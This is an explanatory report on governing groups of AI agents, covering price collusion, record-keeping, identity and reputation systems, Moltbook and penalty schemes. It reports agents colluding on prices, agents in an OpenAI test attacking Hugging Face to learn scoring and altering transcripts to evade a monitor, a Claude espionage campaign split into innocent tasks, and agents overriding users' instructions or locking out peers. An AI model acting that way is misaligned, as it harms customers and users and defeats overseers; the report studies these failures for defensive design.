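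The game is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In the textbook version, every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and there are 90 customers. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and earns 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15 gets all 90 customers and earns 450, until the others respond. Repeated price cuts push the price down towards 10, which is good for customers. The sellers would earn more over time by all staying at 16, but this works only if they can notice a price cut and respond quickly.

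Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices through public listings when they didn't. In a private message during the first round, one agent proposed that they coordinate, because "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to divide the market into niches.

Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, and that price would be close to 10. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, which Anthropic doesn't report.

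Publishing prices can help human sellers coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They concluded that the published figures had probably helped the firms avoid undercutting one another.

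Agents that run on the same model might choose the same high price without seeing one another's prices. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Cutting off communication between copies of one model therefore doesn't make them independent.

Removing a private channel can also deprive auditors of evidence. Without the channel, an auditor has only a series of similar prices instead of a written agreement on minimum prices, which makes it harder to justify a penalty for collusion. A market operator may do better to log private messages than to ban them, and to delay or aggregate the prices that sellers see. Hiding prices from sellers while showing them to buyers would be difficult, because a seller's agent could pose as a buyer.

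Other groups of agents need more communication. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules. An operator should therefore ask who would benefit if the agents reached an agreement. Agents that share a queue can all gain from an agreement, while sellers that agree on prices gain at their customers' expense.

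### Records that nobody reads

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

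The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway. Some also treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

How much peers influenced the agents is unclear. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It identified an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them and a wish to help peers or the group in 21, but the investigators didn't check these classifications closely. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board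 unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do. Peers occasionally restrained each other. When one agent asked on the board whether it could email a stranger to request data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea.

OpenAI could have read the messages, but nobody there did in time. According to Anderson, the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these tests, and had wiped an earlier message board without noticing that it existed. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none that tried. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

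Reading the record afterwards was difficult too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company set the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

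Agents had also altered the record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators saw only small tests of this. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look there. An operator should therefore store logs where agents can't change them, and compare the logs with records from a separate source, such as the computers the agents contact.

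An overseer who reads each agent's log separately could miss a harmful plan, even if every log is accurate. In a 2025 case that Anderson also describes, a hacking group had Claude divide a cyber-espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Anderson warns that adding another AI monitor won't solve the problem if bad behaviour still earns a high reward in training, because agents may learn to hide it.

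### Minutes, open meetings and the Federal Reserve

Human committees have long had to decide how much to record. Under Robert's Rules, minutes state what the assembly did and leave out what members said. This protects free discussion, but a later reader can't tell why the assembly made its decision or which facts it overlooked. Open-meeting laws go further. The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, for example, requires many federal bodies to meet in public, with some exceptions.

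Central banks have made very different choices about which records of their meetings to publish and when. When Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) compared three of them, the European Central Bank kept its minutes secret for 30 years. The Bank of England published minutes soon after each meeting but no transcripts. The US Federal Reserve published both, but held back the transcripts for five years.

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly complete transcripts of these meetings. The Federal Reserve hadn't planned to publish them but soon agreed to, and members could assume that it would publish future ones too. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publishing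 transcripts would reduce the public record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Because the change was a surprise, researchers could compare how the same people spoke before and after it. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) does this for the 19 members serving at the time, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. The paper separately analyses two parts of each meeting, the first in which members gave prepared views on the economy and the second in which they responded to Greenspan's proposal for interest rates.

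The table shows changes as a percentage of the average before November 1993. The last column shows how much more or less a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | All members | Newer members compared with veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited when discussing interest rates | +45% | +78% |
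| Separate statements on interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions about interest rates | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | No clear change | +3.5% |

The greater use of numbers suggests that members prepared more thoroughly, especially the newer ones, who had more to gain from looking competent. Newer members also raised a wider range of topics than veterans when discussing the economy. But the debate about interest rates became less of a conversation, as members spoke for longer, asked fewer questions and seem to have relied more on prepared remarks.

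The evidence for conformity is weaker. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members disagreed with the chairman less often after the change. Hansen and colleagues argue that a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes, such as those in the economy. They instead compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings and found a small increase in conformity among the newer ones. But they estimated dissent from the topics members talked about, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of spoken disagreement.

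Newer members also gained influence over which topics their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. They didn't measure whether the committee's decisions improved.

Transcripts are valuable because the committee's votes are usually unanimous or nearly so, even when members have disagreed in the discussion. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the committee's decisions have followed the chair's preferences much more closely than those of any other member. A reader who saw only the votes would greatly overestimate how much the members agreed. Similarly, an operator who keeps only a group's final answer can't know whether its agents agreed for good reasons or privately disagreed.

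Publishing transcripts can also push the real argument into private conversations. One former member recalled that Greenspan would visit the Washington-based members one by one before a meeting to explain which decision he was leaning towards. Agents could likewise move their discussions off a channel they know people are monitoring, if they have another.

Some agents conform more when they expect an evaluation, as GPT-5.1 did in the vote on which fruit to display. To test whether expecting a human reader has a similar effect, an operator could tell some groups of agents that a person will read their discussion, tell other groups nothing, and compare how often the agents object and how many facts they share. If readers make agents more guarded, the operator could keep the full log for audits and safety checks but not use it to score the agents. OpenAI already tries to avoid training its models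 on their written reasoning, which may be why agents in the July incident did not alter theirs.

That candour may not last. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee spoke freely before October 1993 partly because they thought nobody would read their words. Future agents will probably expect theirs to be read because, as Anderson notes, accounts of the July incident will almost certainly end up in their training data.

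## Proof of identity and reputation between agents with different owners

If a log shows that a seller's agent lied about its stock, the buyer can do little without knowing whose agent it was, and can't avoid the agent in future without recognising it. An operator that runs every agent in a group already knows which is which, but agents with different owners have to prove who they are.

Suppose a bakery's agent wants to order flour from an agent that claims to represent a mill. An identity system should answer four questions:

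| Question | Answer in this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The one that holds a particular secret key | Another agent uses its name |
| Who answers for it? | The mill | The mill denies any connection |
| What may it do? | Sell up to 500 kg of flour until 31 December | It sells more, or carries on in January |
| Has the bakery dealt with it before? | Yes, it delivered on time in March | A cheat returns under a new name |

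*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, is an early proposal to give an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would be linked to information that others may need, such as safety certifications or whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and his co-authors consider IDs most useful where AI systems can have large effects, for example when the systems make payments.

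The first and last questions are harder to answer about software than about people. An owner can copy an agent along with its key, and the bakery can't tell the copies apart. The owner can also replace the underlying model and keep the key, so the agent that delivered in March may now behave quite differently.

### One exchange, step by step

Several recent systems combine decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which an agent or its owner creates without a central registrar, with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent. Both rely on pairs of digital keys. The agent signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

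The first five steps below follow the system that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentDID*.

1. **Registration.** The mill creates two key pairs, one for managing the identity and one for the agent's everyday use. It records the agent's DID and both public keys on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls.
2. **Issue of credentials.** An issuer, such as an auditor, confirms that the agent belongs to the mill, tries out its tools and runs a benchmark. It can check which model the agent uses by requesting a new text and looking for that model's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. It then signs credentials that record the results.
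3. **Challenge.** The bakery's agent sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Signed reply.** The mill's agent combines the number with its credentials and signs the package with its everyday key.
5. **Check.** The bakery's agent looks up the public key and checks the signature. It confirms that the number is the one it sent, so a thief can't reuse an old reply. It also checks that it trusts the issuers, that they signed the credentials, that the credentials belong to this agent and that none has expired.
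6. **Revocation.** If the agent misbehaves, the mill withdraws its authority early.

AgentDID checks expiry dates but does not check for early withdrawal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for holding owners accountable that includes a check for early withdrawal. Its software carries out an agent's action only if the owner has registered the agent, permitted the action for that period and not revoked the permission.

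The timing of a revocation matters because it takes a while to become final on a blockchain. In the paper's worked example, Alice's trading agent submits a $50,000 trade, and Alice revokes the agent's permission five blocks later. (A block is a batch of entries, and the example assumes a new one every 12 seconds.) The revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect at block 25. The trade must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, because it is worth more than $10,000. By then the revocation is final, so the software rejects the trade. If Alice had waited until after block 44 to revoke permission, the revocation might have come too late.

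### What the tests measured

Ramil and colleagues offer proofs and this example, but no experiment. AgentDID reports 100 registrations on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Each took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the real one. Checking an identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain.

AgentDID then tests whether the other agent is ready to work by having it summarise a text, look up the date and run a calculation. It also checks that both agents have the same record of their conversation. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. This is fast enough for a flour order, though 50 pairs are far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind. They didn't test the system against attacks, and instead support its security with a proof that assumes issuers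 are honest.

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier prototype in which language models ran the authentication procedure themselves. It had two organisations with two agents each. The models followed written instructions to decide what to do next, while ordinary software created and checked the signatures. With GPT-4.1, agents from different organisations almost always authenticated each other, though this was tested in only ten runs. The same model usually failed in one of the two tests within an organisation.

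Some agents forgot data they had received, and others waited forever for the next message. Models also misspelled or dropped parts of a credential while passing it on, invalidating its signature. These failures are inconvenient but safe. But in one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that checking only one side was enough. One then issued the other a credential, against its instructions.

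Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary software and limit the model to deciding when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret unusual claims. This seems right, because a fixed program can't be persuaded to skip a check.

### Standards in 2026

Most of the technical formats exist. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, adopted a standard for decentralized identifiers (DIDs) in 2022 and the current version of its standard for verifiable credentials in May 2025. Microsoft and the European Commission already run systems that use such credentials, though not specifically for agents.

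Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different developers exchange messages. It relies on ordinary web security, such as the certificates that websites use. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues had to add credential exchange themselves. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their identity and authorization.

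It is much less clear whose credentials an agent should accept. The EU's eIDAS regulation provides for official lists of trusted issuers, but it covers people and organisations. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting it to the agents that act for them. Without a similar system, each owner has to choose which issuers to trust, and a signature from an unknown issuer provides little assurance.

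### What a valid credential doesn't show

The mill's agent can pass every check and still lie about the quality of the flour. A credential also doesn't show that the agent is competent today, since a benchmark result describes the agent that the issuer tested. Agents that use Agent2Agent advertise their own abilities on "agent cards". Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent exaggerated its abilities to win tasks without faking its identity. AgentDID's readiness test makes this harder, but an agent could pass by forwarding the test to a more capable agent.

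Ramil and colleagues try to detect a swapped model from changes in behaviour. In their example, an agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm if this changes by more than 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers it. But a slow network could also trigger the alarm, and the system would miss a dishonest replacement that stays within the limits on every measured feature.

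Credentials also don't show that two agents are independent. One owner can register a thousand agents, each with a valid identity, and have them vote the same way or praise the same seller. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In 2002 John Douceur showed that a system can't reliably prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

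Ramil and colleagues argue that registration fees make mass registration too expensive. But at AgentDID's estimated price, a thousand identities would cost $880, much less than someone might gain by rigging a large auction. Limiting the number of agents per owner would work better, but only if the system can identify the owners. In the accountability framework, an owner may also be identified only by a DID, and a company could register agents through several subsidiaries.

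### Four scouts, one liar

A reputation can help where credentials can't, because it records how an agent has behaved. To use reputation, an agent has to notice who has been unreliable. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout saw part of the situation, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listening agent that a scout might be unreliable.

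The overlap made it possible to catch the liar. If one scout reports that the northern road is fast and two others report that it is slow, the first is probably wrong. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, and with one that averages all the reports. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on route choices stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better.

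Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't act on this unless prompted. An operator could instead run the rule about contradictions in software, but the rule depends on knowing which scout sent each report. If the liar uses duplicate accounts to control two scouts, both can contradict an honest scout, and the rule then excludes the honest one.

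### Learning from a track record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to teach agents to use their peers' past performance. An agent sees how its peers answered five earlier questions, then receives a new question along with their answers. As the paper defines the task, the history doesn't mark which answers were right, so the agent has to judge them itself. An agent with a common misconception could therefore give its best ratings to peers that share it.

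In a first experiment, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models on this task, then swapped the peers' roles for the final question only. A model that relied on the track record would have trusted the peer that was now wrong. But one model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose slightly in programming. It had learned to judge the peers' arguments and largely ignored their history.

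The researchers then split the task into two steps. The agent first sees only the history, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one. It then sees the new question and answers, together with its profiles. The researchers trained small models by rewarding them for naming the right peer. The larger models followed the two steps without training.

The hardest test had four peers that ran on the same model. One gave the right answer with an explanation, and the other three argued for wrong answers that contained small errors. These are the results on 90 general knowledge questions:

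| Model | Alone | With peers' answers and reasoning | With profiles as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

These gains are probably larger than an operator would see in practice. The researchers gave the honest peer the right answers, so an agent could score 100% by identifying and copying it, but real experts make mistakes. When the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly, Gemini 3 Pro with profiles got one fewer question right than it did alone. The samples are also small. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on a set of only 40 science questions.

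Relying on reputation also creates a weakness. When a peer with a good record suddenly gave a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Models that ignored the peer's history were much harder to fool this way. A dishonest agent could exploit this weakness by being reliable on small matters and lying when the stakes are high. An agent should therefore give a track record more weight when it can't check a claim itself, but Zhou and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily.

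Reputations are also much less useful if agents can discard bad ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by the economist Eric Friedman and the information scientist Paul Resnick, analyses communities whose members can change their names freely. Members of such communities have to distrust newcomers, because any newcomer may be a cheat using a new name, and this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

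### Moltbook's identities and karma

The largest public test of such systems so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It had more than 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). An agent signed up with an API key, a secret code that works like a password, and linking the account to a person was optional.

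On Moltbook, anyone with an agent's key could act as that agent. The security firm Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could read and change the site's database, which contained 1.5 million of these keys. The data also suggested that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million accounts, or about 88 each, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. DIDs would have limited the damage from such a leak, because a site needs to store only the agents' public keys. They would have done less to stop people from creating many accounts, because at AgentDID's price, 1.5 million identities would cost about $1.3 million, or $78 per person.

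Some owners used their duplicates to flood the site. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same message for creating a cryptocurrency token posted 2,411 times under 136 names.

Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Moltbook couldn't tell whether an agent was "actually AI or just a human with a script". In early February the site added a check that works like a reversed CAPTCHA. To post, an agent has to solve a disguised arithmetic problem within five minutes, and ten failures lead to suspension, according to the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

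A person can pass this check by giving the problem to a chatbot, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around it to run spam campaigns. Moltbook also briefly suspended at least one agent for failing the check, even though the account was obviously automated. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes this agent, eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

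Moltbook's reputation system, karma, is based on votes from other accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequally posts and upvotes were distributed among accounts, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have equal shares and 1 if a single account has everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, so a tiny minority of accounts received nearly all the upvotes. Accounts that joined early had more upvotes, partly because they had more time to collect them.

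Karma is a poor guide to whether an agent tells the truth. Voters reward posts they like and don't have to check a claim before voting. In a popular post quoted by Chen and colleagues, the poster complains that Moltbook rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". The public data contain only vote totals, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent's votes came from its own copies. A market could do better by letting only agents that completed a purchase rate the seller, and by counting only one rating per owner.

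### Who is really speaking?

Many of Moltbook's most famous posts, in which agents discussed their consciousness or founded a religion, may have come from people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish posts that people prompted from posts that agents made on their own. Most of the agents used software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time.

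Li used the timing of an agent's posts to judge whether a person was influencing it, dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Intervals of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1. Intervals of half an hour, half an hour and 11 hours have the same average but give about 1.2. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as influenced by a person. The other 29.9% were in between.

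These figures are rough at best. An outage can make an autonomous agent look human, since ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 give a value of 1.5. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, so an analysis has to leave out that gap. Promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles could have supported the classification but were unrelated to it.

Li's best evidence comes from the restart after this outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. This fits Li's interpretation, but it may only mean that attentive owners reconnected first.

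Regular timing doesn't make the content an agent's own, either. *When Agents Talk* notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, so an agent can promote its owner's message every four hours without further prompting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers data up to the end of March, concludes that an outsider can't tell whether a given agent is autonomous. Researchers who study how agents behave need to know whether an agent is autonomous, but someone deciding whether to trust it has more need to know who answers for the account. An identity system can record who that is without establishing who wrote each post.

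### Hidden from peers, known to an operator

Response anonymization keeps agents from building a reputation with one another, but an operator can still keep track of who is who, as a journal's editor does in double-blind review. A group of agents could have three layers:

- The other agents see a temporary label, such as "Agent 3", and any credential relevant to the question, such as access to a medical database.
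- The operator knows each agent's DID, owner and track record. It can exclude duplicates, give reliable agents' votes more weight and update their records afterwards.
- An investigator can obtain the link between a label and an owner if something goes wrong.

The accountability framework already lets an agent disclose only some of its attributes, but the disclosure always includes the DID, which peers could use to recognise the agent later. The operator would therefore have to check the DID and pass on only the label. It should also keep descriptions vague, because publishing a 97% success rate identifies an agent if no other agent has that rate.

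Friedman and Resnick proposed a related solution for people, in which an intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a community. Nobody else learns the person's real name, but the person can't return under a new pseudonym, so their reputation stays with them. This works as long as everyone trusts the intermediary, which in a market shouldn't be one of the sellers.

Nobody seems to have tested hidden names and reputations together. Choi and colleagues tested only the first, and Zhou and colleagues only the second. A combined test could compare groups whose agents see one another's track records with groups in which only the operator uses those records, to weight the votes.

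### Witnesses with something to gain

Courts often have to decide how much to believe someone who would benefit from being believed. English common law once barred people with a financial interest in a case from testifying. This kept out some liars, but also many people who knew what had happened. Parliament abolished the rule for most witnesses in 1843, and in 1851 it allowed the parties to testify in most civil cases. Judges and juries now generally hear such witnesses and take their interest into account, and the other side can question them about it.

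Courts have also changed how they treat a lone witness. Continental European courts once generally required two eyewitnesses for full proof of a serious crime. In common-law courts, one credible witness is usually enough, though the US Constitution still requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction. If agents followed a general two-witness rule, they would reject the decisive facts in a hidden profile, where only one agent knows each of them.

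A statement can be more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. US courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one that was clearly against the speaker's interest if the speaker can't testify. By the same logic, the bakery's agent should believe the mill's agent more readily when it admits that a delivery will be late than when it praises the flour.

An operator could copy this approach by showing an agent's interest without its name, for example "Agent 3, acting for a seller". Anthropic's scout test could show whether this helps. The researchers would tell the listening agent that one scout earns money if the listening agent chooses the northern road. That scout would lie in half of the runs. In the other half, it would be honest and would be the only scout that knows the southern bridge is closed. The label is useful if it helps the listening agent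 resist the lie without making it ignore the warning.

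## Rules with sanctions, and who enforces them

If the mill's agent lies about its flour, the bakery can use an identity system to find out who is responsible, but that alone doesn't penalize the mill. An operator can write a rule against lying into the agents' prompts, or build software that makes some violations impossible. It can also leave agents able to break the rule and impose a sanction if they do.

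### What happens without enforcement

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, that came to about 20,500 requests for every accepted job. An agent that waits between requests is at a disadvantage if the others don't, so this can happen even when no agent is hostile. An operator that owned all the agents could probably fix the problem with an instruction or a software limit. If the agents had different owners, each owner would gain by ignoring the instruction, so only the limit would help.

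Communication isn't always enough to keep agents cooperating. When Anthropic's agents could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, they all settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

In the experiment where three agents each had to move the same program to a different programming language, nobody had the authority to settle conflicts. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. A conflict could end with one agent locking out the others, all but one giving up, or all three accepting a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

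Mythos 5's truce rate of 98%, mentioned in the first section, makes it look more peaceful than it was. The rate measures how conflicts ended, not whether agents did damage beforehand, and in some episodes one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents invented their own rule. They held a tournament to see which of three languages made the program run best, and the losers kept their promise to give way. But the agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking. In other episodes, agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which most users would probably prefer.

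### A public graph of penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties work better than a written prohibition. Two agents each ran a firm that could sell products A and B in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price.

Suppose firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the earlier experiment that the researchers set out to replicate, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity. Using that formula, the firms can earn more by dividing the market:

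| | Each firm sells both products | Each firm sells only its cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The first column is the competitive equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own quantities. The firms can reach the outcome in the second column without exchanging messages. If firm 1 stops selling B, firm 2 can see this in the market data and stop selling A.

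A penalty should deter this if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, here about $356 a round. A fine of 35% of a colluding firm's profit would cost $630, so it would need at least a 56% chance of being imposed. A fine of 100% would need only a 20% chance.

The researchers published their rules as a "governance graph", which lists the states a firm can be in and every permitted move between them. The enforcement software can't impose a penalty that isn't in the graph. A case goes through these steps:

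1. An ordinary program checks the public market data each round. It looks for firms that change their output together, keep their quantities unusually similar, dominate a product or specialise in one.
2. If the figures cross fixed thresholds, the program opens a case that names the rule and the evidence.
3. A second program requests a move, such as from "active" to "warning". A controller checks that the graph allows it, carries it out and records it in a permanent log.
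4. The next prompt tells both firms their status and how to recover. A warning costs nothing.
5. If the pattern continues, the firm pays 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, for example for five rounds.
6. Two clean rounds in a row earn a credit, which reduces the fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

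The researchers compared this system with a market without rules and with one where each agent's prompt contained a written "constitution". The constitution prohibited coordinating, dividing markets and restricting output, and said that decisions might be monitored. Each condition had 90 runs, spread across three models and the three possible pairs of them. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and depends on how much more concentrated and specialised production was than in the competitive equilibrium.

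| | No rules | Constitution only | Graph with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The constitution's effect varied. It lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Each average comes from 15 runs.

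The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough. The system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. One GPT-5 Mini firm still faced a 100% fine in round 25, after paying more than $3,000.

It is less clear that customers benefited. The system penalises concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score measures the same two things. But specialisation isn't always harmful. If firm 1 alone made all 73.3 units of A, customers would still pay $63.33, and production would cost less because firm 1 makes A more cheaply. The score would still count this as severe collusion. The main comparison includes no prices, and the fall in profits doesn't show that customers benefited, because fines also reduce profits.

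The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Firms under the graph received regular notices to diversify, while firms under the constitution received the same general text every round. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines add.

### When agents have to pay for enforcement

In the Cournot market, the researchers supplied the enforcer, so the agents didn't have to use their own resources for enforcement. Members of a community without an enforcer may have to use theirs to punish one another.

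Economists study this with public goods games. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a shared pot, which grows by 60% and is then split equally among them. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 tokens to that player, so someone who contributes nothing gains 12 tokens compared with contributing everything. If the others can pay one token to take three from this free-rider, they can cancel the gain by spending four tokens between them, but each would prefer the other two to pay.

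People often punish free-riders. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), who found that punishment by peers sustains cooperation, and by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues (2006), whose participants chose to move to groups with sanctions.

In the game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), each player could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. Adding punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents that were punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. This lack of retaliation doesn't explain why punishment failed to raise agents' contributions, since retaliation would, if anything, make cooperation harder.

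*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the group with sanctions received extra tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing one another, at one token per unit. According to the paper's full title, the reasoning models became free-riders.

The Cournot agents changed their behaviour when a program calculated a penalty and provided instructions for avoiding it. The games and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, an operator has more reason to enforce rules through a central service, perhaps paid for by a fee on every member, than to expect agents to police one another.

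### Complaints on Moltbook

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. It examined how they reacted when many posts were for creating a cryptocurrency token. These made up 57.2% of about a million posts, and 96% of all posts on 9 February.

Feng and colleagues looked at 160 communities unrelated to such tokens. The flood reached 47 of them. Across all 160, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the tokens, and a language model classified 305 of those posts as complaints. Some complaints came from communities the flood hadn't reached, which the researchers interpret as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries.

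These complaints don't amount to enforcement, because a complaint doesn't remove a post or penalize its author. They were also rare, with about one for every 2,000 token posts, and appeared in only 21 of the 47 flooded communities.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The 6.7 million comments in its dataset had only 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents also rarely stayed to argue, since 91.4% of authors never returned to comment under their own posts, and in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Feng and colleagues similarly report that few conversations went beyond a first reply. The two papers therefore agree on most of the facts. Agents sometimes objected to spam but almost never downvoted it, although downvoting was their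 only way to penalise it.

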